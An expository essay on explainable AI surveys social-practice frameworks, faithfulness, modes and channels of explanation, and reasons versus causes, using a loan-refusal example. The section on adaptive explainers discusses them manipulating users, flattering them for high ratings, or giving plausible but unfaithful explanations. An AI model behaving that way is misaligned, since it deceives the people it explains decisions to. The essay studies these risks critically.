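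It is less obvious that adults dealing with an institution resemble children learning from a parent. A parent usually wants the child to succeed, and both can see the task. A lender and a refused applicant have partly opposed interests, and only the lender can see the model.

### The job-seeker's example

The Paderborn group illustrates its framework with the example of a job-seeker. A deep-learning system compares this person with similar clients and recommends a very unusual combination of further training as the best available strategy. The job-seeker's questions are hard to foresee. They may want a justification so that they can challenge the recommendation, or they may accept it and want guidance on the next steps. Their questions may also change as they learn more about the field of work the system suggested.

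The group expresses the process in a simple notation. $C_{EE}[t]$ is the explainee's understanding of the explanandum at time $t$, and $C_{ER}$ is the explainer's own understanding of it. The explainer can't observe $C_{EE}[t]$ directly and has to infer it from what the explainee says and does. The result of this inference is $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$, the explainer's model of the explainee's understanding. $G_{ER}[t]$ is the goal, meaning what the explainer thinks the explainee needs to understand. The explainer then chooses the next move according to the gap between the goal and the model:

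$$\Delta\bigl(G_{ER}[t],\,M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])\bigr)$$

To see how this would work, suppose that the system has recommended a course in nursing assistance together with one in database software, and that an adaptive program explains the recommendation:

| Time | Job-seeker's understanding $C_{EE}$ | Explainer's model $M_{ER}(C_{EE})$ | Goal $G_{ER}$ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The system has mixed me up with someone else" | Does not see how the two courses fit together | Know which jobs require both | Describe jobs in hospital records |
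| 2 | Understands the jobs, but believes that the courses are compulsory | Understands the jobs | Know which jobs require both | None, because the gap seems closed |
| 3 | Wonders whether refusing is possible, and asks | Does not know what the options are | Know the options and the grounds for the recommendation | Explain that refusing is possible, and how the system compared clients |

At time 1 the gap guides the explainer as intended. The program infers from the job-seeker's puzzlement that they don't see how the courses are connected, and it supplies the missing information. At time 2 the gap is zero even though the job-seeker has misunderstood something important, because $\Delta$ compares the goal with the explainer's model of the person, not with the person's actual understanding. The job-seeker's question at time 3 corrects the model and changes the goal. A job-seeker who was too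 intimidated to ask would have left without learning of the mistake.

The notation is more a research plan than a working method. The group lists the main steps as open questions, including how an explainer should infer understanding from signals, calculate the gap and revise the goal. The notation also has no term for the recommendation system itself. The system's computation is represented only through $C_{ER}$, the explainer's understanding, which may be wrong. If $C_{ER}$ included the mistaken claim that the courses matched local vacancies, the program could monitor carefully, adapt well and reduce the gap to zero while giving a false explanation.

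The group itself points out that the formalisation also leaves out the macrolevel, the social setting from which the partners take their roles and expectations. It covers only the microlevel, the group's term for what happens between the two partners during a conversation. In the example, the macrolevel includes the employment agency's rules on whether a client may refuse a course.

### What "practice" adds to "interaction"

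The Paderborn group calls explaining a social practice, rather than just an interaction, because it follows an established but flexible pattern that both partners know before they meet. The group takes its account of the pattern from the linguist Miriam Morek, who compared how children explain things at home and in class. Morek identified five "jobs" that the partners carry out together. They establish that a topic is relevant, agree on what is to be explained, set out the procedural, conceptual or causal relations that make sense of it, close the explanation, and move on to other talk.

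The transfer of knowledge that Miller emphasises belongs to the third job, as do LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals, so the framework doesn't compete with them directly. These methods don't help with the first two jobs, which a lender who sends an applicant a list of scores has done alone by deciding what the letter should be about. The lender also does the fourth job alone, deciding when the explanation is over, because an applicant who receives a letter can't signal that the matter is still unclear.

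The practice also assigns roles. In the job-seeker's case, a person asks and a system answers, and the setting presents the system as more knowledgeable. INF Wiki's *Social practice* quotes a stronger claim from the proposal for TRR 318, a research centre on explainability to which much of the Paderborn group belongs: a social practice determines the social relations and power structures in a situation, and through them how people will interpret an explanation. "We recommend this course" would be advice from a friend, but it may sound like an order from an agency that can cut the job-seeker's benefits, however patiently the program explains the recommendation.

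According to the proposal, practices also work on two timescales. People bring expectations from earlier explanations into each new one, which then confirms or changes what they expect next time. If clients who ask "why?" regularly get useful answers, asking becomes normal at the agency. If they get a standard paragraph instead, they will probably stop asking, and the agency may conclude that nobody wants explanations.

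This part of the argument goes furthest beyond ordinary advice about user-friendly design, and it is also the hardest to test. A researcher can count questions or check whether somebody understood, but it is much harder to say in advance which result would show that a practice had *not* shaped a conversation.

### From the framework to social XAI

Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn University, who led the work on the 2021 framework, later helped turn it into a wider research programme. In September 2023, she and two colleagues brought together researchers from several disciplines for four days in Japan. In their report on the meeting, *Social Explainable AI* (2023), Främling, Lim and Rohlfing proposed that explainer and explainee actively shape an explanation together, rather than the explainer delivering a tailored one.

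A handbook of more than 600 pages, *Social Explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), followed. It describes social XAI (sXAI) through three characteristics of social interaction: patternedness, incrementality and multimodality. It defines sXAI as systems that interact with users so that the explaining can adapt to them step by step, as the context unfolds, and yield a relevant explanation. Both the human and the AI count as active partners.

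Patternedness means that different contexts and goals produce different roles and familiar sequences of moves. At the meeting in Japan, Anna-Lisa Vollmer illustrated this with the psychologist Jerome Bruner's observations of parents reading picture books with small children. The parent calls for the child's attention, asks what something is, supplies the correct word and responds to the child's attempt. The pictures and words change, but the sequence stays the same, which helps the child notice the one new thing, the name. Vollmer contrasted this with robots that learn from people, where the developer fixes the pattern in advance to suit the learning algorithm, so the human has to adapt to the machine.

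Incrementality means that each contribution builds on earlier ones. This is the clearest difference between sXAI and a system with one explanation for doctors and another for patients. Kary Främling described a method that answers a series of questions about choosing a car, including "Why?", "Why not?", "Why A and not B?" and "What if?". The answers still come from calculations on a model, so researchers can keep the methods of ordinary XAI while sXAI changes how a person gets to the results. In this literature, multimodality means using several channels, such as speech, images and gestures.

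Rohlfing goes further in TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, an announcement of the handbook, where she calls explainable systems "of little use" if they lack awareness of context and do not interact with users. This is too strong as a general claim. Ribeiro and colleagues learned from a plain list of words, which didn't have to adapt to them, that their classifier was relying on message headers instead of religion. But they were experts looking for faults in their own model. Rohlfing's claim is more convincing when users know little about a system and can't tell what a list of words is supposed to show them.

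### Explaining without transparency

If understanding arises between the partners, it may not require anyone to look inside the machine. The sociologist Elena Esposito, who also worked on the 2021 framework, thinks it does not. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) distinguishes two properties that XAI researchers often treat as one. A system is transparent if people with enough skill and information can see what it does and why. It is explainable if it can take further steps to make itself understandable, which need not reveal how it works.

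Her argument relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Luhmann held that each person in a conversation constructs their own thoughts, prompted by what the other says. He denied that anything passes between them, contrary to the usual view that a speaker sends a thought to a listener, who then has the same thought. Neither person ever has access to the other's mind, but this is normal in communication, and people coordinate perfectly well without it.

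When communication breaks down, one person can ask the other for an explanation. The reply reformulates the original remark and adds something that helps the other person go on. It doesn't disclose the speaker's brain processes, or even necessarily the thoughts behind the remark. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the partner understands enough "to respond, object, elaborate". She concludes that machines could meet the same test by reformulating their processes, even if the reformulations draw on different information from the original computation.

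Esposito argues that explaining a system need not make it less capable, because an explanation produced after the decision need not affect how the system decides. If so, developers would not have to choose between powerful models that nobody can understand and weaker ones that people can follow, as many researchers believe they must. She also sees a double standard in demanding that algorithms reveal the processes behind their conclusions, since people accept descriptions and rationalisations from one another.

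The comparison with people is weaker than it first appears. People who give reasons usually commit themselves to something. A loan officer who says "we refused you because of the missed payment" implies that a similar applicant with a clean record would have a better chance, and the applicant can hold the officer to that. A separate program that restates a model's decision creates no such commitment unless the model actually treats applicants that way. People also know a lot about what usually motivates other people but have little comparable experience with neural networks.

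For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if users can make sense of what the machine communicates, but she accepts that this does not guarantee they will use its results in the right way. She treats the social consequences as a separate question that explainable AI cannot settle. The Paderborn group is more ambitious. It wants explanations to empower people to act in an informed way, which is difficult if the information is wrong.

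### Whether the social view loses the truth

A person can find an explanation relevant, discuss it and leave satisfied even though it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations therefore applies especially to sXAI, which by definition aims at relevance.

For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews. The interviewees looked for cues such as details of real experience, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for a language model, which then explained the verdicts of a program that detects fake reviews. They asked 166 other people to compare these explanations with a standard display highlighting the words that most influenced each verdict.

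Participants preferred the texts on all six qualities the researchers asked about. On a scale from -2 to +2, where 0 meant no difference, the average advantage ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Most of the six ratings were so closely related that they may largely reflect one overall impression. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the texts were faithful to the detection program. Participants may have preferred the texts because they described how *people* spot fake reviews.

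Naveed and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. An explanation can be faithful to the model but useless to the person who receives it, like highlighted words that seem arbitrary, or it can make sense to people while its relation to the model remains uncertain. They argue that neither kind is safe, because even an unintelligible display can mislead users by making them feel they have seen how the system works.

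Their solution is "double accountability". An explanation should make the system's decision procedure intelligible and checkable (model-fit) and connect the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess (world-fit). When a program flags a review as fake, for example, the reader wants to know both why it did so and whether the review really is fake. Researchers would have to test for model-fit and world-fit separately. This is a sensible standard, but so far it is only a proposal.

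Those who hold the social view have a better reply, which follows from their own account of what explanations are for. The unfaithful letter attributes the refusal to unstable employment. The applicant understands it and responds by returning with proof of a steady job, but the lender refuses again because the model doesn't use employment. By Esposito's test the letter succeeded at first, yet it led the applicant to prove something that had no effect on the decision. Anyone who wants explanations to help people act or object therefore has a social reason to demand faithfulness, at least about whatever people will rely on. The reply is weaker where nobody acts on the explanation, because a comforting falsehood may then never be discovered.

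Complete faithfulness would be too strict a requirement for explanations. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness to the AI's behaviour. Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses the explanation's length as a proxy. If the other three conditions hold, the explanation can't be short. The paper concludes that explanations should often cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

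Somebody has to decide which parts matter, and a conversation is one way to find out. But the theorem doesn't justify false explanations. "The missed payment counted against you" is an incomplete account of the lender's model, but it is true, unlike the letter about unstable employment.

A similar objection applies to the evidence that users don't care about faithfulness. People who don't want to see an algorithm's mechanics may still expect what they are told about them to be accurate. Patients rarely ask how a laboratory performs a blood test, but they would be angry to learn that it had made up the result. Meske and colleagues report that their users never expressed a wish to understand algorithmic mechanics, and that one thought technical transparency "irrelevant" for people who don't understand the underlying concepts. They take this to confirm that formal measures of fidelity are aimed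 at the wrong kind of understanding. They also acknowledge the danger of inaccurate explanations, and add that even an accurate explanation can lead users to infer things it doesn't support if it is very easy to follow.

### Whether an adaptive explainer would manipulate people

The loop that helps a job-seeker understand a recommendation could also wear down their resistance to it. In the Paderborn group's notation, $G_{ER}$ is what the explainee needs to understand. If the agency replaced it with "accepts the course", the program could keep monitoring and adapting exactly as before. It would track which arguments made the job-seeker hesitate and which reassured them, and adjust its next message accordingly.

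In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) argue that social XAI may be more persuasive than ordinary XAI. Users take part in the exchange and tend to treat the system as human, and both make the system seem more trustworthy, however good its explanations are. A static list of scores can also mislead, but a social system can change its approach when a user looks doubtful.

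Explanations can deceive without anyone intending it. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) attributes some deceptive explanations to malice and others to a combination of technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities. A company that trains its explainer to earn high satisfaction ratings might end up with one that flatters and reassures people, because they rate such explanations highly. Naveed and colleagues count persuasiveness among the qualities of a good explanation, but they also warn that language models could manipulate consumers with persuasive explanations that have little basis.

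Whether such a system would be manipulative depends on what manipulation is, and the contents of the handbook *Social explainable AI*, by Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026), list several competing theories. If manipulation has to be intentional, the company above is probably not manipulating its users, but it may well be if it is enough that the influence bypasses a person's reason, or that the influencer is indifferent to whether the person ends up with good reasons. Theories that don't require intent fit adaptive systems better, since the harm to the user is the same whether or not anyone planned it.

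Alpsancar and Klenk also see a benefit in adaptivity. Skilful users, including those with what they call "healthy distrust", can question an adaptive system until it gives them an explanation that is relevant and adequate for their purposes, which they cannot do with a static display. But such questioning takes considerable skill and gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to mislead. Alpsancar and Klenk observe that it also conflicts with the promise that AI will save people effort.

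Keeping part of the explanation the same for everyone may be a more dependable safeguard. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), which draws on the work of the computer scientist Paul Dourish, also holds that understanding arises in interaction, but does not equate interaction with conversation. It argues that people understand a system when it gives them stable, public structures that they can return to and act on, with dependable consequences. The paper contrasts a decision rule that people can see and edit with a decision they can mainly talk about. If the lender published its table and its limit of 40%, an adaptive program could still help applicants read them. Two applicants could also check what the program had told them against the same table, and notice if it had told them different things.

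Developers could similarly let a program adapt its wording but not its facts. Naveed and colleagues make this restriction possible by separating *what* to explain from *how* to explain it. The restriction would be a safeguard only if the content came from the model, but in their system the choice of content followed people's ideas about fake reviews.

### Explanations that people do not want

In *Ethics and Normativity of Explainable AI*, a call for articles on explainability as a social practice, Matzner, Alpsancar and colleagues write that explainable AI is not in itself helpful or wanted and "can also be a burden". They disagree with much of the literature, which treats more explanation as better, and ask when and for whom an explanation is likely to be valuable.

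Explanations take time and attention, and interactive ones take more. The applicant, who may have just received bad news, has to think of questions, answer the system's questions and show whether they have understood. The Paderborn group notes that people receiving an explanation come under pressure at some point to demonstrate understanding. Machines may ease this pressure a little. The group cites a finding by Howley and colleagues that students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

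Explanations can also shift responsibility to the people who receive them. Once a company has explained how it uses personal data, it may treat customers as having accepted the risks, even though few of them could judge those risks. The Paderborn group endorses Andrew McStay's criticism of the idea that people are rational economic agents who can decide how to protect their information. It warns against making empowerment one more demand on people. Someone refused a loan might reasonably prefer a lender that decides fairly to one that decides unfairly but discusses the decision at length.

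The social view can answer part of this. If explaining is a joint activity, the explainee can decline to start it or can end it, and a short answer can be better than a full one. The group says that more information is not always better and that partial knowledge may be enough for a quick and reasonably accurate decision. Someone who defines a good explanation only by its completeness has no obvious reason to stop explaining.

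But the explainer shouldn't decide for others that an explanation is unwanted. The lender saves money by assuming that applicants aren't interested, and applicants who don't know that the model uses only two facts have little reason to ask about them. It would be better for the lender to offer a brief answer, keep the fuller one available and let the applicant choose. The lender would also have to keep a record of how it reached the decision, because an auditor, a court or the next applicant might ask to see it even if this applicant never did.

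## Modes of explanation and channels of communication

An auditor, a court and the applicant would each look for something different in that record, and they might want it in different forms, such as a spreadsheet, a letter or a conversation. Researchers use "modality" to mean either a kind of explanation, such as one that gives a cause or one that defends a decision, or a way of communicating, such as speech or gesture. sXAI researchers use it in the second sense when they call interaction multimodal. It is clearer to call the kind of explanation a mode and the way of communicating a channel, because the two vary independently. The lender could defend its 40% limit in a letter or aloud, and could report the 60% estimate either way.

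### Four modes for one refusal

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by two distinctions. An explanation can be mechanistic, dealing with how a model works, or social, dealing with the people around it. It can also be particular or general. This gives four modes, and the lender could use any of them:

| Mode | What it explains | What the lender could write |
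|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic (mechanistic, particular) | What in the model led to one output | "Your estimate was 60%. With a higher income it would have been 30%, and without the missed payment 20%." |
| Expectation (mechanistic, general) | How the model tends to behave | "A missed payment raises anyone's estimate, but only people who also have a low income go above 40%." |
| Explication (social, particular) | The output, in a form that a given person can understand | "You asked why we approved your sister. She earns as little as you do, but she has never missed a payment." |
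| Role (social, general) | Why the lender uses the model, and under what rules | "We use the model to limit our losses. A manager set the limit, and a member of staff checks every refusal." |

Yao relies on a philosophical account of causation in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. An explanation is then useful because it identifies something people could change. They would change the inputs to get a different estimate from the existing model, or change its design to get guarantees about all its estimates. An applicant who can't follow an explanation needs it presented differently, and one who objects to how the lender uses the model needs different rules or a person in charge.

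No mode can replace the others. Yao compares a role explanation to establishing that the person who wrote a wrong prescription was a doctor. This shows whether they were allowed to prescribe, but not whether they misjudged the case or relied on a faulty instrument. Diagnostic explanations, in turn, can miss causes outside the system. An aircraft's flight recorder can reveal abnormal readings before a crash, but the cause may lie in maintenance or operating procedures. Yao therefore wants researchers to call LIME, Shapley values and similar methods "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody mistakes their results for a full explanation.

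Yao's scheme is not fully symmetrical, because "particular" refers to one output on the mechanistic side and to one person who has to understand on the social side. As a result, the scheme has no mode for defending a single decision. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to somebody else with the same name. The refusal would be wrong even if the lender gave a correct diagnostic explanation, a clear explication and an honest account of the model's role.

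### Rationale, purpose and justification

In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for public-sector teams, Leslie (2019) identifies four aspects of an explanation, which correspond to aspects of human reasoning. The formal logic is the sequence of operations that turns inputs into outputs. The technical rationale is what the parts of the model contribute to the output. The social meaning puts this rationale into everyday terms, and the moral justification shows that the decision is permissible, fair and safe.

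These aspects build on one another. Leslie wants a team to start its justification with the plain-language account of why the system produced an outcome, then weigh that account against ethical criteria. In the case of the mistaken file, the lender would have to defend refusing this particular applicant because of a specific missed payment, and the applicant could reply that the payment wasn't theirs. Leslie also wants teams to explain an outcome as if a person had reached it by reasoning from evidence. This makes the explanation easier to follow, but it can also suggest that the model weighed considerations when it had only fitted a pattern.

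Leslie's discussion of the technical rationale gives a good example of an assurance that an expectation explanation can provide. A model is monotonic if increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction. If an employer's model is monotonic in exam scores, and two candidates differ only in their scores, it can't select the one with the lower score and reject the other. The lender's model is also monotonic, since each problem raises the estimate whatever the other fact is. It isn't linear, because a low income adds 10 points for one applicant and 30 for another. The lender can therefore promise that paying on time will never count against anyone, but it can't give one figure for how much a low income matters.

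Philosophers and education researchers also distinguish how an artefact works from what it is for, and call this its dual nature. *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024), a study of people explaining a board game, calls these two sides Architecture and Relevance. Architecture includes the pieces, the rules and the conditions for winning, while Relevance includes what makes the game challenging or interesting. Midway through, explainers believed that their partners had learned more about the game's challenges but still lacked some of its rules. The explainers' impressions are not test results, but they suggest that a person can grasp one side before the other.

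A system's purpose depends on where one draws its boundary. The lender's model is meant to predict default, a purpose Yao would treat as part of the mechanism. The lender uses it to refuse loans, a purpose that belongs to the model's social role. Neither purpose is a justification in Leslie's sense, since an unfair system can also serve its purpose well.

### Purpose and audience

The lender needs some way of choosing among so many modes. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, argue that a good explanation gives its audience the information they need to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. They illustrate this with a man who says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can use it to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he knows as much about it as before, but he says he doesn't understand it because the purpose is now to repair it.

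By this definition, a system is explainable only to a particular person for a particular purpose. The lender's whole model fits in a table of four numbers, but an applicant who hopes to qualify next year also needs to know how much income counts as "low". Until someone tells them, even this simple model isn't fully explainable to them for that purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether the estimates are accurate needs records of who actually defaulted.

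A simple rule can also fail to explain a system's behaviour. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule is meaningless to a person. If they show the turn-off to a main road leading to the junction, the rule makes sense, and an engineer can work out whether it will still hold during a diversion. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the engineer knows what the rule refers to but not why it works.

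People who use a system may not want the explanation that researchers expect. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians weren't interested in the cause of the sepsis, because it wouldn't change the treatment. They wanted to know which data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was designed to support.

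A simpler approach is to match explanations to roles. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide audiences into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and decision subjects, and note that one person can have several roles. They recommend explaining a model's overall behaviour mainly to developers and validators, and single cases to operators and subjects. This is a reasonable starting point, but a refused loan applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the lender treats other people, which an explanation of their own case can't show.

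Nyrup and Robinson avoid this problem because they derive the purpose from the conversation in which people are discussing whether the system is explainable, not from the audience's role or even what the audience wants. Their framework therefore allows for the possibility that applicants *should* be able to check for discrimination, even if none of them has asked to.

### Whether anything can count as an explanation

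If how good an explanation is depends on its purpose and audience, anything may seem to qualify as a good one. Nyrup and Robinson consider an AI system that predicts that a patient won't recover from a coma. The patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, information about the positions of the stars would be a good explanation.

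Nyrup and Robinson accept this conclusion but deny that it matters much. Relatives usually want a story that is also true, and astrology can't give them one. A doctor who offered them only a coherent story would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson consider this a stronger criticism than denying that astrology could ever explain anything. They also leave room for the view that comfort should sometimes come before accuracy, for instance when a patient is dying.

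Yao limits pluralism more firmly by holding each mode to its own standard. In the loan case, the diagnostic explanation is wrong if a higher income would not lower the estimate to 30%. The expectation explanation is wrong if any applicant's estimate doesn't fit the pattern. The explication fails if the applicant still can't follow it. The role explanation fails if nobody actually checks the refusals, or if the arrangement falls short of what society expects of a lender.

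Yao also requires an explication to match the mechanism it describes. The letter about unstable employment does not meet this requirement, even if the applicant finds it clear. A simplification may still meet it. For example, physics teachers start with Newton's laws, which are inaccurate at very high speeds, because they are easier for students to understand and work well within known limits.

Separate standards are only useful if explainers can't switch modes when challenged. If an applicant disputes that their employment affected the estimate, telling them that a regulator has approved the model doesn't answer their objection. A lender could also choose a convenient purpose at the outset. If it decides that applicants only need to know not to apply again, a blunt letter saying so would be a good explanation by Nyrup and Robinson's definition. They say that their framework is neutral about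 which purposes matter. It requires the lender to state its purpose, so that others can object, but they have to base their objections on ethics or law.

### Knowing about a system and knowing what to do

The standard for an explanation depends on what it means to understand something. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, knowing *that* something is so, from enabledness, knowing *how* to do something. Both can be shallow or deep. Native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" and when to say "I read", but many couldn't explain the difference. A learner may state the rule correctly and still misapply it in conversation.

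An applicant who can repeat that 60% is above the 40% limit, but doesn't know what to do about it, has some comprehension and little enabledness. A broker who has submitted hundreds of applications might have enabledness but little comprehension, able to tell which applications will succeed without knowing how the model works. Buschmeier and colleagues expect extreme cases to be rare, because each kind of understanding usually helps the other develop.

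They illustrate this with a bank website that rejects a customer's loan application. The customer asks the system how the result would change with a different income, loan amount or repayment period. The customer's comprehension deepens on discovering that small changes to several of these can achieve more than a large change to one. After more experiments, the customer can predict the system's decisions and work out which loans it would approve. Buschmeier and colleagues regard deep understanding of both kinds as necessary for agency, the ability to control and adapt one's environment.

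The customer in this example already knows how to ask contrastive questions and interpret counterfactuals. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that with a conventional system like this one, the customer is solely responsible for reaching an understanding, whereas a social system would help. But no explainer can supply everything that agency requires. An applicant may know that a higher income would change the decision but have no way to earn more. Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that people have unequal access to resources, though their model covers only what people know and can do.

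An explainer also has to find out which kind of understanding someone has reached. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish claiming to understand, for example by saying "I see", from demonstrating it by doing something or asking a question that only someone who understood would ask. They cite research on dental students who said they had understood a procedure, but the way they moved to look into the patient's mouth showed their supervisors that they hadn't. Conversely, some learners who could neither solve a mathematical problem nor explain it in words made gestures that contained relevant information, and these learners were more likely to benefit from further explanation.

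### What each channel contributes

In many studies of robots that explain themselves, the robots do so in words. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review of work on robots and other embodied agents, sorts their signals into speech, text, movement, imagery and a mixed group of other signals. It suggests that researchers prefer words because language can express so much and an explanation would be hard to give in beeps. But sentences take effort to interpret, and other signals may be quicker to grasp. For example, if a robot turns towards a cup before picking it up, a person nearby may not need to hear "I am about to pick up the cup."

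When an explanation is spoken, the speaker can stress a word ("your *income* wasn't the problem") and change course halfway through a sentence. A written explanation lets people read at their own pace, reread difficult passages and show them to an adviser.

Images are good at showing several things at once. The lender's table makes it obvious that only one of the four kinds of applicant is above the limit, which would take a few sentences to explain in text. Papadopoulos (2023) argues that explaining a classification through two channels is more complete and easier to understand than using one, but supports this with an illustration rather than a test. Two channels can also contradict each other, for instance if the text attributes the classification of a spider to its legs while the image highlights the web, so developers would have to check both against the model.

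Gesture can show shapes and movements that are awkward to describe. In their report on the meeting in Japan, Rohlfing and colleagues give the example of someone who explains a rainbow by drawing the path of the sunlight in the air. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), an experiment on explaining technical artefacts, researchers asked people to explain the board game Quarto! well enough for their partner to win, but kept the game out of the room. The explainers couldn't point to the pieces, so they had to decide what was worth describing. The researchers also wanted recordings they could use to study gesture, on the theory that gestures reflect how people are thinking.

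The listener uses these channels too. Rohlfing and colleagues mention that listeners may nod to show understanding, or look at the speaker and breathe in before asking a question. An explainer who monitors such signals doesn't have to wait for the other person to speak.

### Timing and ambiguity

The channels only work together if they are timed correctly. A loan officer can identify the applicant's case by saying "this is you" while pointing to the 60% in the table. If the officer points a moment too late, after starting to talk about the applicant's sister, the gesture identifies the wrong case. A machine that talks and gestures has to coordinate the two just as closely, and a machine that watches its user has to work out which part of the explanation made the user frown.

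The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues report that earlier research found trust and understanding improved when autonomous systems explained an action before taking it. The best moment is still uncertain, especially when the user is busy with something else. A late explanation may be better for a driver than an early one that distracts them from the road.

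Nonverbal signals are often ambiguous. A nod can mean "I understand", "go on" or merely "I'm listening". Posture and gaze also change continuously instead of coming in separate units as words do, so a program has to decide where one signal ends and the next begins. Rohlfing and colleagues add that people are sometimes vague on purpose. An applicant may look doubtful to avoid saying outright that they disbelieve the loan officer.

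*Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (2026) illustrates the levels of understanding a system would have to distinguish. It uses recordings of people explaining a board game in German, annotated for whether each person was looking at their partner, at the table or away. Explainers and explainees later watched their own recordings and judged how well the explainee had understood at various points. Of the 807 judgements analysed, 360 were of full understanding, 199 of partial understanding, 151 of no understanding and 97 of misunderstanding. Misunderstanding is probably the hardest to detect from gaze, because people who have misunderstood may feel, and look, as though they have understood. The judgements could also be wrong, because they record what participants believed and not how they did on a test.

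### What a text-only system loses

A system that communicates only through typed text can't point, or detect hesitation in a user's voice or confusion on their face. This matters most when people don't put their confusion into words. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (2023) describes a person who couldn't follow what a robot was trying to do after it behaved unexpectedly. She didn't ask for clarification, but her body language showed that she was uncertain, which a text-only system would have missed.

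Adding channels also has drawbacks. Rohlfing and colleagues warn that a robot's body can create expectations that the machine doesn't meet, and that the noise of its movements can interfere with speech recognition. In the handbook, Rohlfing and colleagues list excessive trust, amplified bias and a drift towards manipulation among the risks of systems that use several channels. They also discuss reading emotion from the face, voice and circulatory system. A refused applicant might benefit if a loan officer notices that they look confused, but still not want the lender to film their face or measure their pulse.

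A text-only system can partly make up for not seeing a user's reactions by asking questions that test understanding. After explaining why a loan was refused, it could ask the applicant whether a neighbour with a missed payment but a higher income would get one. A correct answer, with the reason for it, would be better evidence of understanding than a nod.

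## Whether a model has reasons, and who owes a justification

An applicant who answers that question correctly can give a reason for the answer. It is less clear whether the lender's model had a reason for its estimate. "It refused me because of the missed payment" sounds like what someone might say about a loan officer. If the sentence means the same thing about a model, the applicant could learn what the model considered a reason against them and dispute it. If it only reports a cause, someone other than the model has to defend the refusal.

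### Acting for a reason

A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with John, who thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. That is his motivating reason, and it explains what he does. But he also knows that his doctor could test him without putting other patients at risk, and he can't be bothered to go. On balance, then, the normative reasons favour going to the doctor.

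A motivating reason can also be mistaken. Someone may eat spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron. The belief explains why they eat it, although spinach's supposed iron content doesn't count in favour of eating it.

Not every cause of an action is a motivating reason. If John had snapped at the nurse because he had skipped breakfast, hunger would have caused his outburst without being a consideration he acted on. The missed payment affected the lender's model, since the applicant's estimate would have been 20% without it. Philosophers disagree about whether the missed payment was also the model's reason.

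### The case for reason explanations

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that some XAI methods already explain outputs in much the way people explain actions. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from its code, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to expect one of the best moves available. Zerilli thinks it is enough that something plays the role in predicting a machine that beliefs play in predicting a person, and he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

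His clearest example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background, because the training pictures of wolves generally contained snow. Zerilli restates this as reasoning: snow indicates a wolf, this picture contains snow, so this is a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow isn't a feature of wolves can see that the classification was unjustified. For Zerilli, an explanation of this kind has to give a person with the relevant knowledge what they need to judge the decision, but it doesn't have to show that the decision was right.

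Zerilli thinks brevity and predictive accuracy are often enough for this. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that the council believed the ban was necessary to protect recreational areas than from seeing scans of its members' brains. Predictive accuracy is a check on the explanation because, if the factors it cites were at work, they should predict the same outcome when the situation recurs. Like Esposito, he also argues from parity, saying that it makes little sense to ask much more of a machine than of the person whose role it takes over.

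Predictive accuracy is a weaker check than this suggests. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age. Race is not an input, but it correlates with both. He grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might well alert an auditor to a racial pattern. But if a prisoner appealed by claiming that the model had used their race as an input, officials could truthfully deny it. To challenge the score effectively, the prisoner would need to know that it came from their criminal history and age.

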